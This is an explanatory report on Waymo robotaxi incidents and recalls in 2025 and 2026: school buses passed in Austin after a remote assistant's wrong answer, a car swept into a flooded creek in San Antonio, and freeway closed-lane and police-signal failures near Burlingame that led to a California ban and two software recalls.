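The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) began investigating Waymo in October 2025 after one of its cars failed to stop properly for a school bus in Georgia. NHTSA then asked the company about 19 similar incidents that the Austin school district had documented. Waymo announced a software recall in December but declined Texas authorities' request to suspend service because it believed its recent fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

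More incidents followed, including one in Austin on January 12, 2026. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by federal accident investigators at the NTSB, describes what happened. An empty Waymo car stopped for a bus with flashing red lights and extended stop arms. It sent a remote assistant in Michigan a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the bus.

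The immediate cause was a person's wrong answer, although the car also failed to recognise the signals with enough confidence to ignore it. Differences in local rules don't seem to explain the error. States differ on whether drivers must stop for a school bus across a divided road, but this road was undivided, where the usual rule is to stop, and the car did stop at first. Five human drivers also passed the bus, so a planner that imitated local traffic might have done no better.

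Austin may also stand out because it keeps better records. The bus had cameras that film vehicles passing its stop arms, and a city without such cameras could have just as many violations but few reports. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a further inquiry into whether the recall had worked. Most of the reported incidents happened after Waymo finished installing the fix, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*.

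### A flooded road in San Antonio

On April 20, 2026, floodwater in San Antonio swept an empty Waymo car into a creek. Navarro and Clayton report in *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio* (2026) that the car had detected the flooded road, slowed down and kept going. The speed limit there was 40 mph. According to recall documents quoted in ABC7 News' *Waymo recalls over 3,500 vehicles after robotaxi entered flooded Texas road* (2026), the cars might slow but not stop for water on faster roads.

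The sensors and detection stage had worked, so this was a planning failure. Waymo had only recently started driverless service in San Antonio, where the weather exposed the flaw, but the whole fleet's software had it. NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026) lists 3,791 affected vehicles and a temporary remedy of tighter weather limits and updated maps. The remedy reduced the risk by restricting when and where the cars drove, but Waymo did not yet have a lasting fix for their driving behavior.

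### Closed lanes near San Francisco

Some failures happened in places that Waymo knew well. In November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's robotaxis from the state's freeways. Three had driven into restricted construction zones near Burlingame, south of San Francisco, and another had tried to get past a police car that was slowing traffic, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*. Waymo issued two recalls days later, Sinkewicz (2026) reports in *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*.

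One of Waymo's two recalls covers closed freeway lanes, and the other covers junctions where a person directs traffic, because the cars didn't always stay stopped for police hand signals. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) puts the number of vehicles at 4,488, Waymo's whole fleet, while a report cited by The Machine Record gives 3,871. Waymo had no reports of collisions or injuries from the closed-lane problem and was still developing a remedy for it.

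Three months earlier, Waymo had said that vision-language models help its cars in situations such as reading police hand signals, and that using maps frees the onboard computer to handle things like sudden detours. Its public dataset includes San Francisco recordings from 2019 or earlier, so a lack of local data is unlikely to explain the Burlingame incidents. Roadworks can make a familiar freeway differ from its map overnight, and a police officer can overrule a traffic light in any city.
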